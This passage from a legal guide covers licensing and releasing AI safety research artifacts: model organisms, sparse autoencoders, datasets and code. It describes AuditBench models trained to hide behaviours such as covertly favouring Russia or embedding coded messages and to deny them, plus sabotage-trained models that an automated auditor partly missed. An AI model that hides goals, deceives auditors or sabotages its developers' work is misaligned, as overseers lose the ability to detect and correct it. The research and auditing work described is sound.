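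The Llama version exploited the errors left out of its training, so it had learned more than a list of habits. Still, a method might fail on the Llama version and work on the Claude version, or the reverse. Partners who agree to publish an open rebuild of a closed model organism should state in the contract which tests the rebuild must pass before it counts as a substitute.

### AuditBench

AuditBench began with an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, so its makers could publish the models they actually studied. They trained each one to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model becomes more and more peppy as a conversation goes on. More worryingly, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hides coded messages about AI welfare in its answers when it believes they will become training data.

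Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour (example conversations or invented documents) and two ways of training the model to deny it. Before denial training, models taught with invented documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts. After the more effective kind of denial training, they confessed on about 2%.

The variety of models mattered. An automated investigator found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model, averaged across its tools, but in only 22.2% on the hardest. Sparse autoencoders helped it find the bias against AI regulation in one model but gave little benefit overall. A lab that had published only the easiest type could have misled others about which tools work.

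#### The licences on the files

The models are on Hugging Face under the account auditing-agents. By June 2026 the account held 154 models and 53 datasets, compared with 56 models in the benchmark. Some of the models have a "research sandbagging" behaviour that isn't among the 14 published ones. The second base model is Qwen3-32B in the March 2026 announcement but Qwen 3 14B in the current paper, and the account has repositories for both. Both sizes are under Apache 2.0, so the difference has little legal effect, but anyone repeating an experiment should check which one they have downloaded.

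The names of the Llama repositories begin with "llama", which probably satisfies Meta's naming rule despite the lowercase "l". It is less clear whether the repositories meet the notice requirements. In September 2025, six months before the announcement, the auditing-agents repository *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* contained an adapter, a model card, and files for splitting text into tokens and formatting conversations. It had no licence label, no copy of Meta's licence and no separate notice file. The makers may have added these since.

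If the repository had contained only the adapter, its publishers could have argued that Meta's notice rules did not apply. But it also includes token and formatting files that appear to come from Llama and are arguably part of the materials Meta licenses. A publisher who wants to rely on the adapter-only argument should therefore leave such files out and tell users to get them from Meta.

The lack of a release licence is a separate problem, because users have no express permission from the people who made the adapter. People at Anthropic, its fellowship programme, the research training programme MATS and the University of Freiburg wrote the paper, and ownership depends on what each of them had signed, so it also isn't obvious whom to ask for permission.

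An outsider could not repeat the recipe under the same conditions. Several Claude models wrote the training data, including one that lacks the usual refusals and is unavailable to ordinary customers. An outsider who used Claude to write the data would also be subject to Anthropic's ban on training competing models.

### The saboteur models

Some model organisms are hard to rebuild in the open. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) examines whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch three models trained to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code.

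A human auditor, helped by an automated one, correctly classified the three saboteurs and two harmless models within two hours. The automated auditor, working alone, flagged only one saboteur. It found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but its summary of thousands of conversations left that evidence out.

The researchers started from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's codebase, and trained it on records of employees' real work. They instructed a model to sabotage the tasks, removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained on what remained. Anthropic has not announced a release of the resulting models, and it is hard to see how it could. Releasing the weights would expose a closed model and perhaps confidential facts about the company, and the sabotage behavior could also be dangerous.

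An adapter would not solve the problem, because outsiders have no copy of the base model to load it into. Publishing the data isn't a good option either, because these records contain Anthropic's own code and conversations. The auditing game used invented documents, which worked just as well for training Llama. Anthropic can share the method, including the two sets of sabotage instructions. Another team could apply them to an open-weight model and its own coding tasks, but the resulting model would sabotage a different organisation.

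A university that wants to be able to publish a model organism should settle the base model and the source of the training data before training starts. A clause promising to release the weights has little value if the laboratory then trains the model on its employees' messages.

### Whether use policies forbid flawed models

Meta's use policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4 forbid people to use the models to "intentionally deceive or mislead others" or to harm others. Read very literally, these rules could cover most of AuditBench, since its makers trained the models to deny their own behavior.

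The ban is better read as a ban on deceiving people. A researcher who trains a model to lie and then questions it has not misled anyone, because they know about the lie. Even in a blind auditing game, the teams know that something is wrong with the model and have agreed to look for it. The policy's examples, such as fraud and disinformation, also involve real victims.

Publishing the model is a little riskier than making it, but an honest description should normally be enough. Meta's policy separately requires developers to tell end users about an AI system's known dangers. A team that wants to keep the exact flaw secret for a blind test can still state prominently that the model has one and is for research use only.

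Deploying the model to the public is riskier than studying it in a laboratory. One of the auditing game's invented errors is that graders dislike answers telling people to see a doctor. The rebuild's makers suggested testing this with a question from someone who has been vomiting blood for two days and wants home remedies. A bad answer is a useful result in a laboratory, but from a public chatbot it could kill somebody, and the operator would have trouble explaining why this was not a use related to harm.

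Meta's Llama 4 policy bans removing safety measures, which is a more serious obstacle. The ban applies to a model organism that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the maker's good intentions don't obviously create an exception. A team planning such a model should ask Meta for written permission or start from a model under Apache 2.0, which has no use policy.

Warnings can also disappear once other people copy the files. Featherless, a commercial host, offers chat with a complete 70-billion-parameter model called *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty*. The name strongly suggests a merged copy of AuditBench's Russia model, or something very close to it. Featherless says the model's card gives no details of its training, and describes the model as suitable for general language tasks. Someone who knows AuditBench would recognise it at once, but other customers have only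 the words "secret loyalty" to warn them.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that model cards are not legally binding. A warning in a model card therefore does not oblige anyone to keep it when they copy the model. If the partners want copies to include the warning, they have to require that in the release licence, and even then they may struggle to enforce it.

### Deciding whether to release

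A partner may be wrong to publish a model organism even if nobody can object under a contract, a licence or an IP right. The safety risk depends on what people could do with the file that they cannot already do, and the partner also has to judge whether the research benefit justifies that risk.

It is easy to decide whether to release a model that grows more upbeat as it talks. The decision is harder for the Russia model, but anyone with the published data and a few rented processors could make something similar, so withholding the weights alone would achieve little. The decision may be quite different for a model that is good at attacking computer systems or conceals dangerous biological knowledge. The adapter for such a model deserves the same caution as the merged model, because anybody can download the base model and combine the two. The training data also deserves that caution if it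 is enough to recreate the ability.

#### A veto

A contract can require every partner's consent before anyone publishes the weights of a hazardous model. Without such a clause, who may publish them depends on who owns the model, and an American co-owner might be free to release it without the others' consent.

A company could use a safety veto to suppress embarrassing results. The contract can limit this by requiring written reasons, accepting only a serious risk of harm as grounds, and applying the veto only to the files. The university could still publish a paper reporting that the laboratory's checks missed a sabotaging model.

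#### Gated access

Partners can also restrict release of the files to people they approve. These restrictions vary greatly in strictness. To download Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), users must share their contact details and accept the licence, which identifies them but does little to test whether they are trustworthy. For a hazardous model organism, the partners would want to know each applicant's institution and purpose, and to have the applicant promise not to pass the files on.

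Gated access works only if the people who make this promise keep it, because nobody can recall a downloaded file. For the most dangerous models, letting approved researchers run tests on a partner's machines is safer. The contract should also name the organisation that controls the repository. Otherwise, control of the access settings may depend on the personal account of a student who has since left.

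#### A default if the partners disagree

Many contracts require the partners to discuss a disputed release in good faith but set no rule for what happens if they still disagree. If publication requires agreement, the more cautious partner can block the release, but if either partner may publish after a fixed period, the less cautious one can go ahead despite the other's objection.

For hazardous weights, caution should probably win, because the partners can publish a withheld file next year but can't withdraw a published one. A permanent refusal would be excessive, however, and gated access is a reasonable compromise. The clause could read:

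> A partner must have the written consent of the others before publishing the weights of a model listed in Schedule 4, whether merged or as an adapter, or the data used to train it. A partner may refuse consent only if it reasonably believes that publication would create a serious risk of harm, and must explain why within 30 days of the request. If the partners have not agreed after a further 30 days, the university will give access to researchers approved by both the university and an independent expert named in Schedule 5. The partners will reconsider publication every 12 months. This clause does not prevent a partner from publishing a paper about the model.

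Silence does not count as consent here, unlike in the clause for ordinary artifacts. If a partner does not respond to the request, the others get gated access after 60 days but still cannot post the files publicly. The partners should add a model to Schedule 4 before they train it, when nobody knows whether the results will reflect well on them.

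## Datasets and code

Partners who cannot publish a model organism can sometimes publish its training data and scripts instead. This avoids most of the base model's terms, but data and code have upstream terms too, and a single dataset can contain material from several owners.

### The layers of a dataset

For example, *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of how AI search tools cite their sources, took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put each one to ten models from five companies. The researchers then downloaded the web pages the models cited and used another model to label the citations.

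The team released the questions under CC BY-SA, Stack Exchange's own licence, which requires users to give credit and to publish any adapted version under the same licence. It released the responses and labels under CC BY and the code under MIT. The team also had copies of about 231,000 web pages but published only their addresses and metadata, presumably because it had no permission to republish the pages.

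| Layer | Who may hold rights | Licence it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | The original writers or publishers | Theirs; if there is none, publish links |
| Prompts written by researchers | Usually the researchers' employers | Any the owner chooses |
| Responses written by a model | Often nobody in the United States | An open licence, within the provider's terms |
| Labels | Nobody for a bare "yes" or "harmful"; the annotator or employer for a written explanation | Any the owner chooses |
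| The selection as a whole | Whoever made the creative choices; in Europe, perhaps also whoever paid to collect the data | Any the owner chooses, but it does not change the terms on the other layers |

Copyright normally covers a detailed scenario, but a one-line prompt may be too short to qualify. In Britain and the United States, freelance annotators usually own the copyright in what they write until they sign it over. A university that paid 30 freelancers to explain their ratings may therefore need each of them to sign over the copyright in their explanations.

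Researchers who publish model responses have to check the terms of every model they used. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice, reviews these terms provider by provider and concludes, for example, that the Llama licence permits "research redistribution of outputs with attribution". The benchmark's own data is under CC BY 4.0, which also permits commercial use. If a provider really allowed redistribution only for research, users could not rely on a CC BY label to use its model's responses commercially.

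Copyright in the selection of a dataset's items requires some creativity. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory, however much work had gone into it. The EU's Court of Justice likewise held in *Football Dataco v Yahoo* (2012) that labour and skill alone are not enough. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of the values that models express, has a better claim than a telephone directory because it reduced about 1.1 million questions to 104 in four stages, the last a manual review. But a model did much of the earlier filtering, and copyright in the selection would not stop anyone from reusing a single question.

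### When the EU database right arises

In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that only money spent on finding, collecting, checking or presenting existing material could earn the EU database right, not money spent on creating the data. The case concerned a database of British horse races that cost about £4 million a year to run. The Board had drawn up the lists of runners itself, so it could not stop a bookmaker from using them.

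A European university that uses a model to generate half a million synthetic documents is creating data, so its spending on computing probably doesn't give it a database right. It would have a much stronger claim if it spent a year gathering existing conversations, removing duplicates and checking them.

No court seems to have decided whether a model's responses to an evaluation are collected or created data. The university could argue that it collected them from the model, as a scientist collects measurements. A rival would reply that they did not exist until the university prompted the model.

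Where the database right arises, it belongs to whoever took the initiative and bore the risk of the investment. In a joint project, that could be the partner that funded and organised the collection, even if another partner's staff wrote the prompts. A contract should therefore name the database right, since a clause that assigns only copyright may not transfer it.

Britain has had its own database right since it left the EU. A British university that made a dataset in 2026 could have the British right but not the European one.

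In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the Court of Justice held that taking a substantial part of a database infringes the EU database right only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. A separate EU exception lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access for computer analysis, and a contract cannot override it. The exception does not cover republishing what they copied.

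### LMSYS-Chat-1M

Many safety researchers use *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that none of these rights protects very well. It contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website. Each user had to accept terms of use that allowed the release. Its makers added scores from OpenAI's moderation tool and left unsafe conversations in so that others could study them.

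Users wrote the prompts and the models generated the answers. The dataset's makers chose not to filter out low-quality conversations, which weakens any claim to a creative selection. They mostly worked at American universities, so the EU database right probably does not apply. Their control therefore rests largely on the agreement that people must accept before downloading the data.

According to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), the dataset's agreement grants a non-exclusive licence to use the data for research and for developing and improving software, algorithms and machine learning models, including commercially. Users may not sublicense it, try to identify anyone, or distribute, copy, disclose or transfer the dataset to third parties. The agreement itself also requires users to follow the terms of whichever model wrote an answer, and lets the dataset's providers demand that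 users delete their copies.

The ban on transfers affects a joint project long before publication. If the university has downloaded the dataset, it can't pass the files to the laboratory, because the laboratory is a third party. Each partner should accept the agreement and download its own copy.

#### What someone who trained an SAE on it may publish

Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on activations from these conversations. What it may publish depends on the item:

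- **The weights:** almost certainly yes, as far as this agreement is concerned. The agreement allows people to develop machine learning models, and the SAE file contains no conversations. Meta's terms are a separate matter.
- **The feature labels:** probably yes, because a label such as "requests for medical advice" is new text. A label that quotes a user is riskier.
- **The text examples that activate a feature:** probably not without permission. They are pieces of the dataset, and posting them discloses those pieces to everyone.

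Losing the text examples matters because people usually work out what a feature means by reading them. A court might well agree that two sentences quoted in a paper are not "the dataset", but that argument is much weaker for a website with examples for tens of thousands of features.

Neuronpedia has pages for the Goodfire SAE's features and lists their source as 10,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, at 128 tokens each. That is up to 1.28 million tokens, or about 0.2% of the roughly 570 million in the whole dataset, estimated from the averages that Zheng and colleagues give. The summary of the agreement does not mention an amount below which sharing is allowed. Neuronpedia may have permission, but that permission would not automatically extend to other SAE makers.

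Researchers have handled the ban in different ways. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) releases statistics, prompts, figures and code but no raw conversations. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) releases labels for individual conversations without the messages, and prints only two excerpts, with identifying details removed. By contrast, *Value Portrait* prints questions from the dataset in an appendix.

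An SAE maker can follow the second approach by publishing the conversation ID and the position of the token where a feature is most active. Anyone who has accepted the agreement could then look up the text.

Another option is to find new examples in a dataset with more generous terms, such as WildChat. Its makers gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and *WildChat* (2024) describes how users had to accept an agreement and then confirm it a second time. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a newer version with 4.8 million conversations is under ODC-By, which allows redistribution with credit. That licence covers rights in the database as a whole but not any copyright in individual conversations. WildChat also includes scrambled IP addresses that could help someone link one person's conversations, so an SAE maker should leave the addresses out of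 any examples.

Changing the training dataset can do much more scientific harm than taking only the published examples from elsewhere. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text poorly represented how a small Qwen chat model refuses requests, while an SAE trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M did noticeably better. A team that chooses its training data for the easiest licence could therefore end up with a less useful SAE.

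### The auditing game's synthetic documents

The documents released with the Llama rebuild of Anthropic's auditing-game model come with no restrictive agreement, but it is hard to say what permission users have.

Marks and colleagues used the original June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write all 522,670 documents. People supplied the list of supposed grader errors and a description of a fictional world in which an Oxford study had discovered them. For each error, Claude suggested types of document, then ideas for each type, and wrote several versions of each idea.

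Most of this text probably has no copyright under the US rule on human authorship. Anthropic could still claim some protection where a document visibly repeats wording from the human-written description. Someone who copied thousands of documents might copy some of that wording, so the lack of a human author does not make the whole collection safe to reuse.

*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* announces the release of the documents but names no licence, and the list of datasets on the auditing-agents account doesn't show one either. The individual dataset pages may give one, so they are worth checking.

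Hugging Face's terms may fill part of the gap. According to ConductAtlas, anyone who makes a repository public on Hugging Face gives every other user a permanent licence to use, copy, share and build on its contents, even if the repository is later made private. The *Terms of Service* define content to include data, code and text. This licence would also help users of the AuditBench adapters that lack a licence label. But it may cover only use through Hugging Face's own services, and an uploader cannot license what belongs to somebody else. Naming a licence in the repository would have been much clearer.

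The answer pairs used in the rebuild's later training have an even more complicated origin. The prompts came from UltraChat, which Zheng and colleagues list among datasets written entirely by models. The fine-tuned Llama wrote the answers, and a model judged which supposed grader errors each answer exploited. People wrote the instructions and designed the procedure, but models produced nearly all of the text.

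A user who trains on these pairs may still need to consider upstream terms. Meta's naming rule applies if they have accepted the Llama licence. Anthropic's ban on training competing models does not bind someone who has never used Claude, but it could once they open an Anthropic account.

AuditBench has a similar mixture. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues combined 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it with 3,000 ordinary ones that Claude wrote in response to UltraChat prompts. Researchers who reuse such data should record which model wrote each part, because later users cannot reliably tell from the text.

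### Combining code from different owners

Code usually has clearer licences than data, but a program can combine code under several licences. If the student's evaluation script uses both the laboratory's private library and an open-source library, what the university may do with the combined program depends mainly on whether the open-source licence is permissive or copyleft.

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets people include the code in almost anything if they keep the notices. A copyleft licence requires people who distribute the code, or works based on it, to pass on the same freedoms. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL).

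| Open-source library's licence | Running the program privately | Giving the program to a partner or the public |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | No conditions | Keep the notices; the other code can stay private |
| MPL or LGPL | No conditions | Share the library's source code, with any changes; separate code can usually stay private |
| GPL | No conditions | License the whole program under the GPL and provide its source code |
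| AGPL | People who use a modified version over a network must be able to get its source code | As for the GPL |

If the library is under the GPL, the student can combine it with the laboratory's library and run the resulting program on the university's machines. Sending a copy to the non-profit is distribution, because the non-profit is a separate organisation, even though it is the university's partner. The university would then have to license the whole program under the GPL. It has no right to do that with the laboratory's library, so it can't send the program.

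GPLv3 has an exception for giving code to someone who works on it exclusively for you and under your control. This exception fits a contractor but would rarely fit an equal research partner.

One GPL file does not automatically turn a company's private code into open-source code, though companies sometimes worry that it will. The owner of the GPL library could sue the university for infringement and have the distribution stopped, but the laboratory never licensed its own library and would still own it. The laboratory might also sue the university for sending its private code to the non-profit.

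Courts have not settled the long-running argument about when two pieces of code form one program. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, generally treats code that loads a library and shares its data structures as part of the same program, but treats two programs that only exchange files or command-line instructions as separate. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* helps someone who publishes a script that calls a GPL library without including any of it, but not someone who distributes the script and the library in one package, because the package contains a copy of the library.

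Open-source licences can also conflict with each other. For example, the Free Software Foundation considers that Apache 2.0 code can go into a program under version 3 of the GPL but not into one that allows only version 2. The partners should check compatibility when they choose a library, since replacing it shortly before publication is difficult.

#### Keeping private code separate

The best way to keep the laboratory's library separable is to store it only in its own repository and have the project code call a numbered version of it through a small set of documented functions. If the student makes the library faster, those changes should go into the library's repository, which records an author and a date for each one.

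This arrangement usually fails because someone copies code. For example, a researcher pastes a 40-line function from the private library into the evaluation script, and a year later nobody remembers where it came from. A licence notice at the top of every file helps, as does a rule that people may import private code but not paste it.

The public version also needs a replacement for the private library. The student could write a slower substitute that uses only open-source code and run both versions on the same tests before publication. Without a substitute, the university can legally release its script, but nobody outside the project can run it.

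A Git repository keeps old versions of every file, so deleting private code from the latest version does not remove it from the history. If the repository ever contained private code, the partners should publish a new repository with only the cleared files and keep the old one privately as a record of who wrote what.

#### What a contributor agreement does

When several organisations add code to one repository, someone has to be able to license the combined code. A contributor agreement gives one organisation that ability. Contributors usually keep their copyright and give the organisation a broad licence to use and relicense their code, but stricter agreements require them to assign the copyright instead.

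Many projects rely on Apache 2.0, which places contributions under the same licence unless the contributor says otherwise. Others use the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate does not transfer ownership or let the project switch to a new licence later.

A broad licence to whichever of the three partners runs the repository is probably enough. An assignment could conflict with the collaboration contract. If that contract has already transferred the student's code to the laboratory, a later assignment to the non-profit transfers nothing, for the same reason that Stanford lost to Roche. The contributor agreement should therefore state that the collaboration contract prevails.

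Each employer should also sign for its own staff, who usually have no authority to license code that the university or laboratory owns.

### Code written by AI

All of these arrangements assume that someone owns copyright in the code. But if the student describes an evaluation script to a coding assistant and adds the output to the repository unchanged, the script may have no copyright under the US rule on human authorship.

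A clause that assigns "all copyright in the project code" to the laboratory would then transfer no copyright in that script. The assistant's provider may have assigned its rights to the university, but it probably had none either. If the university makes the common promise that it owns the copyright in everything it delivers, it may also break the contract by delivering the script, even if the script works well.

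A university might have no copyright in the machine-written parts of its code, and how much this matters depends on the licence it chose. The MIT licence already lets companies use the code in closed-source products, so the university would lose little more than an enforceable right to credit. Under the GPL it would lose much more, because it might be unable to stop a company from putting the machine-written parts into a closed-source product.

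#### Whether editing is enough

People who use coding assistants can fairly reply that they do much more than type a request. They plan the program's structure, reject bad versions, rewrite functions and decide how the parts fit together. The Copyright Office accepts that copyright can protect some of these contributions. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image its maker built by selecting and combining many AI-generated parts.

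That registration protects the selection and arrangement of the parts, but not the individual parts. A similar registration for a program would stop someone from copying the whole program, but perhaps not from taking one function. Copyright also does not protect coding choices dictated by efficiency or compatibility, so if there is only one sensible way to arrange an evaluation script, copyright does not protect that arrangement.

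So human editing can be enough, but the protection may be thin, and it will be hard to prove unless somebody kept a record. The simplest way to keep one is to commit the assistant's version first and the person's changes afterwards, so that the commit history shows who wrote which lines.

The script could have an owner in Britain but none in the United States, because the British rule on computer-generated works would probably make the student the author, provided that the script counts as original.

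#### Terms that do not depend on copyright

Partners can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing duties about files as well as rights in them. For example:

> The files listed in Schedule 6 are results, whether or not any IP right protects them. Each partner will give the others a complete copy of its files, including source code, within 14 days of finishing them, and will state which parts an AI system wrote. Until a file is released under this agreement, no partner will use it outside the project or give it to anyone else. No partner will bring a claim against anyone for using a released file in line with its release licence.

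The duty to hand over the files gives the laboratory a working copy even if there is no copyright to assign. The secrecy term keeps the code private before release and may preserve it as a trade secret. Neither term binds a stranger who finds a leaked copy, although trade secret law might.

The promise not to sue is useful to outsiders because they don't have to work out whether the partners owned anything. The *Research Use of Data Agreement v1.0*, a standard form that the Swiss research institute Idiap hosts on its website, contains a similar promise for datasets. The provider promises not to sue users, or anyone who receives the data from them, as long as they follow the terms. The agreement also leaves people free to use any part of the data that is in the public domain, so it does not restrict machine-written text that nobody owns. The promise binds only the provider, so a writer whose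 work is in the dataset without permission could still sue.

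## Choosing a release licence and documenting it

A release licence can only pass on permissions the partners have, so they need a list of what went into an artifact before they choose its licence.

### A procedure for each artifact

1. List every file in the release and everything that helped to make it, including the base model, datasets, code libraries and any model that wrote, graded or filtered the data.
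2. Record the owner, licence and exact version of each item, and save a copy of the licence. If an item has no licence, assume that nobody may copy it without permission.
3. Write down what each licence requires for this artifact, such as notices, names and use restrictions that must reach later users.
4. List the release licences that the partners would accept, and cross out any that conflict with a requirement from step 3.
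5. If no licence is left, replace the component that causes the conflict, publish it separately, leave it out or ask its owner for permission. Then start again.
6. Get written consent from every owner and from any partner with a right to object.
7. Publish the files with the full text of each licence that applies, the required notices and the list from step 1.

Two licences can conflict in either direction. An MIT licence on a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model permits too much, because it allows uses that Google forbids. A non-commercial licence on a program containing GPL code permits too little, because the GPL requires the publisher to allow commercial use. Let *G* be the uses that the release licence permits. For each upstream licence, let *P* be the uses that the partners may permit and *R* the uses that they have to permit. The release licence works only if

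*R* ⊆ *G* ⊆ *P*

for every upstream licence. Sometimes no *G* satisfies this. If a program combines a GPL library with a library for non-commercial use only, the first requires the partners to permit commercial use and the second forbids it.

An item can be on the list without affecting the release licence. For example, if the partners trained an SAE with an MIT-licensed library, the SAE file contains none of the library's code, so it doesn't need to include the library's licence notice. The first four steps don't depend on results, so the partners can do them before training starts.

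### One licence or several

Separate licences for weights, data and code usually work better than a single licence, which applies the strictest terms to the whole release. If the partners put a Llama model organism, its training data and its evaluation code under Meta's licence, someone who wants only the code has to accept conditions about Llama.

The files also carry different rights. A patent licence is useful for code, while a European dataset may need permission under the database right. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI group, recommends Creative Commons licences such as CC BY for papers, model cards and other documentation.

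Using several licences in one release gives people more chances to make mistakes. The Linux Foundation's Michael Dolan reports that academics found it complicated to work out which licence text belonged in which part of a release (Dolan, 2026, in *For Approval*, a submission to the Open Source Initiative). A single licence is simpler if the partners own everything in the release, but they rarely do when they build on another company's model. Putting each artifact in its own repository, with its own licence file, avoids most of the confusion.

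### What each licence leaves out

| Licence | Suitable for | Main duty when passing files on | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Code and weights | Keep the licence and notices; mark changed files | Database rights, trade secrets and model outputs |
| MIT | Code, especially short scripts | Keep the copyright and permission notice | The same gaps, and no express patent licence |
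| CC BY 4.0 | Datasets, labels and documentation | Give credit and mention changes | Patents, and software matters such as source code |
| Responsible-AI licences | Weights whose makers want to forbid some uses | Pass on the use restrictions | Uses that the list of restrictions doesn't mention; often data and code |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | A model and the files released with it | Keep the licence and notices of origin | Harmful uses; a dataset or program published without a model |

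A licence that omits a relevant right doesn't always cause trouble. The MIT licence doesn't mention the database right, but a university that released a dataset under it would have difficulty suing a user for infringing that right, because the university had apparently invited people to use the data. A company's lawyer may still prefer a licence that mentions the right.

None of the four permissive licences requires people who copy a model organism to keep the warning about its flaw. If the base model is under Apache 2.0, the partners can add that requirement to their own terms for the modified version.

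Responsible-AI licences can forbid uses such as surveillance or spreading misinformation but, like the old Gemma terms, they won't satisfy a grant that requires an open-source release. Chae and colleagues also note that the developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with it. They propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models, with a use policy attached and explicit rules on outputs.

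#### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 and released version 1.1 in May 2026. It lets people use the released materials without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. This helps with weights, because users don't have to know which of those rights, if any, applies. It also places no conditions on outputs, so someone can train another model on them without following a naming rule like Meta's.

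Use of OpenMDW is growing from a small base. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own website, reports that 12 groups of publishers had used it for 48 models or model groups by August 2026. Nvidia has adopted it for several model families.

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative in August 2026, and two reviewers objected to different clauses:

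- Anyone who sues over a patent or copyright in the released materials loses all rights under the licence. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, points out that a programmer who sued because a model had copied their work could also lose the right to use the code released with it. Apache 2.0 ends only the patent licence, and only after a patent claim.
- Recipients are "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, argues that this may be a duty that users can break, and that nobody can perform it for a model with undisclosed training data. A publisher facing a lawsuit could then end a user's licence to protect itself.

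The second clause sits among the disclaimers, so a court might read it as a warning that the publisher accepts no responsibility. But the permission depends on compliance with the whole agreement, which makes Chestek's reading plausible. Dolan replied that some of the remaining objections were about what open-source licences ought to do, and that the Initiative should address them by changing its rules for future submissions. The Initiative does not seem to have announced a decision. Partners whose funder requires an approved open-source licence should therefore use Apache 2.0 or MIT for now.

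OpenMDW also cannot replace a base model's terms. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* explains that publishers still have to comply with the licences on any third-party material they include.

### The three partners' release

Suppose the laboratory, the university and the non-profit can't publish the laboratory's closed model, so they repeat their experiment on a Llama 4 model and on Qwen3-32B, which is licensed under Apache 2.0. The engineer fine-tunes both to conceal a behaviour, and the student trains an SAE on each. The non-profit labels the features and tests the models with its harness.

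The partners are all in Britain or the United States, and the laboratory is far too small to need a separate licence from Meta. Their contract lets each partner own and publish what it makes, but a partner needs the others' consent to publish a model organism's weights.

When they list the components, they find three problems:

- The engineer used Llama to write the conversations that taught both models to conceal the behaviour. Under Meta's naming rule, the Qwen model would therefore need a name starting with "Llama". To avoid this, the engineer has Qwen write a new set and retrains the Qwen model, and the partners repeat its tests and retrain its SAE.
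- The university adapted 40 of its 600 prompts from a benchmark under CC BY-SA. It can't publish those prompts under CC BY, so it moves them to a separate file.
- The student's scripts call the laboratory's private library. The student writes a replacement that uses only open-source code.

They can then release the following:

| Artifact | Release licence | Notices to include | Who must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
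| Fine-tuned Llama 4 weights | Llama 4 Community License | Meta's licence and "Notice" file; "Built with Llama"; a name starting with "Llama" | The laboratory, with the other partners' consent |
| Fine-tuned Qwen weights | Apache 2.0 | Licence text; Qwen's existing notices; a statement that the laboratory changed the weights | The laboratory, with the other partners' consent |
| SAE for Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 | Licence text; the university's notice; "Llama" first in the name as a precaution | The university |
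| SAE for Qwen | Apache 2.0 | Licence text; the university's notice | The university |
| Feature labels | CC BY 4.0 | Credit line; the model that wrote them | The non-profit |
| Training conversations | CC BY 4.0 | Credit line; the model that wrote each set | The laboratory |
| The university's own 560 prompts | CC BY 4.0 | Credit line | The university |
| The 40 adapted prompts | CC BY-SA | Credit to the benchmark; a link to the licence; a note of the changes | The university |
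| Evaluation harness | MIT | Copyright and permission notice | The non-profit |
| Training and analysis scripts | Apache 2.0 | Licence text; notices for any included code | The university |

The university can sign for the student's work only if the student has assigned any rights in it to the university. The partners should name the models that generated the conversations, because people who train on the Llama set may have to follow Llama's naming rule. Copyright may not cover machine-written text, so the partners can't rely on CC BY to get credit for the labels or conversations.

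Meta prescribes the exact wording of the notice for each Llama version. The Llama 3.2 licence requires almost the same sentence as earlier licences but with a different version number, so a notice file copied from an older project would be wrong.

The Qwen release will also be available to more people, because Apache 2.0 has no equivalent to the EU exclusion in Meta's use policy. According to Meta's guidance, someone who lives in Paris and works for a British company could use the Llama version at work but not for a personal project.

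OpenMDW would simplify this release only slightly. If the partners published their files together with the SAEs, OpenMDW could cover everything except the two sets of fine-tuned weights and the 40 adapted prompts, and the partners would need four licences instead of five.

### How often documentation fails

Many publishers choose a licence label on Hugging Face and do nothing more. In a February 2026 audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues measured how often the licence text and notices are missing.

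The researchers began with about 1.9 million Hugging Face models and kept those with at least one "like", along with their base models. They found the datasets each model listed as training data, then searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded the models. This produced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

The main test used the 28,724 chains in which all three items were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The program ScanCode checked the licence, notice and README files. An item counted as fully documented if it contained at least 90% of the licence text and a copyright notice.

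| Item | Number checked | Lacked the licence text | Fully documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 8.1% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Among the 15 verified publishers with the most followers, 7 of 462 items were fully documented. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences between model answers, is labelled as MIT-licensed but doesn't include the licence text.

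The difference in how applications and models document their licences probably has more to do with the websites that host them than with the people who release them. GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, while Hugging Face displays a label from the model card. That label can link to a missing licence file, as Qwen's does.

#### Whether notices survive

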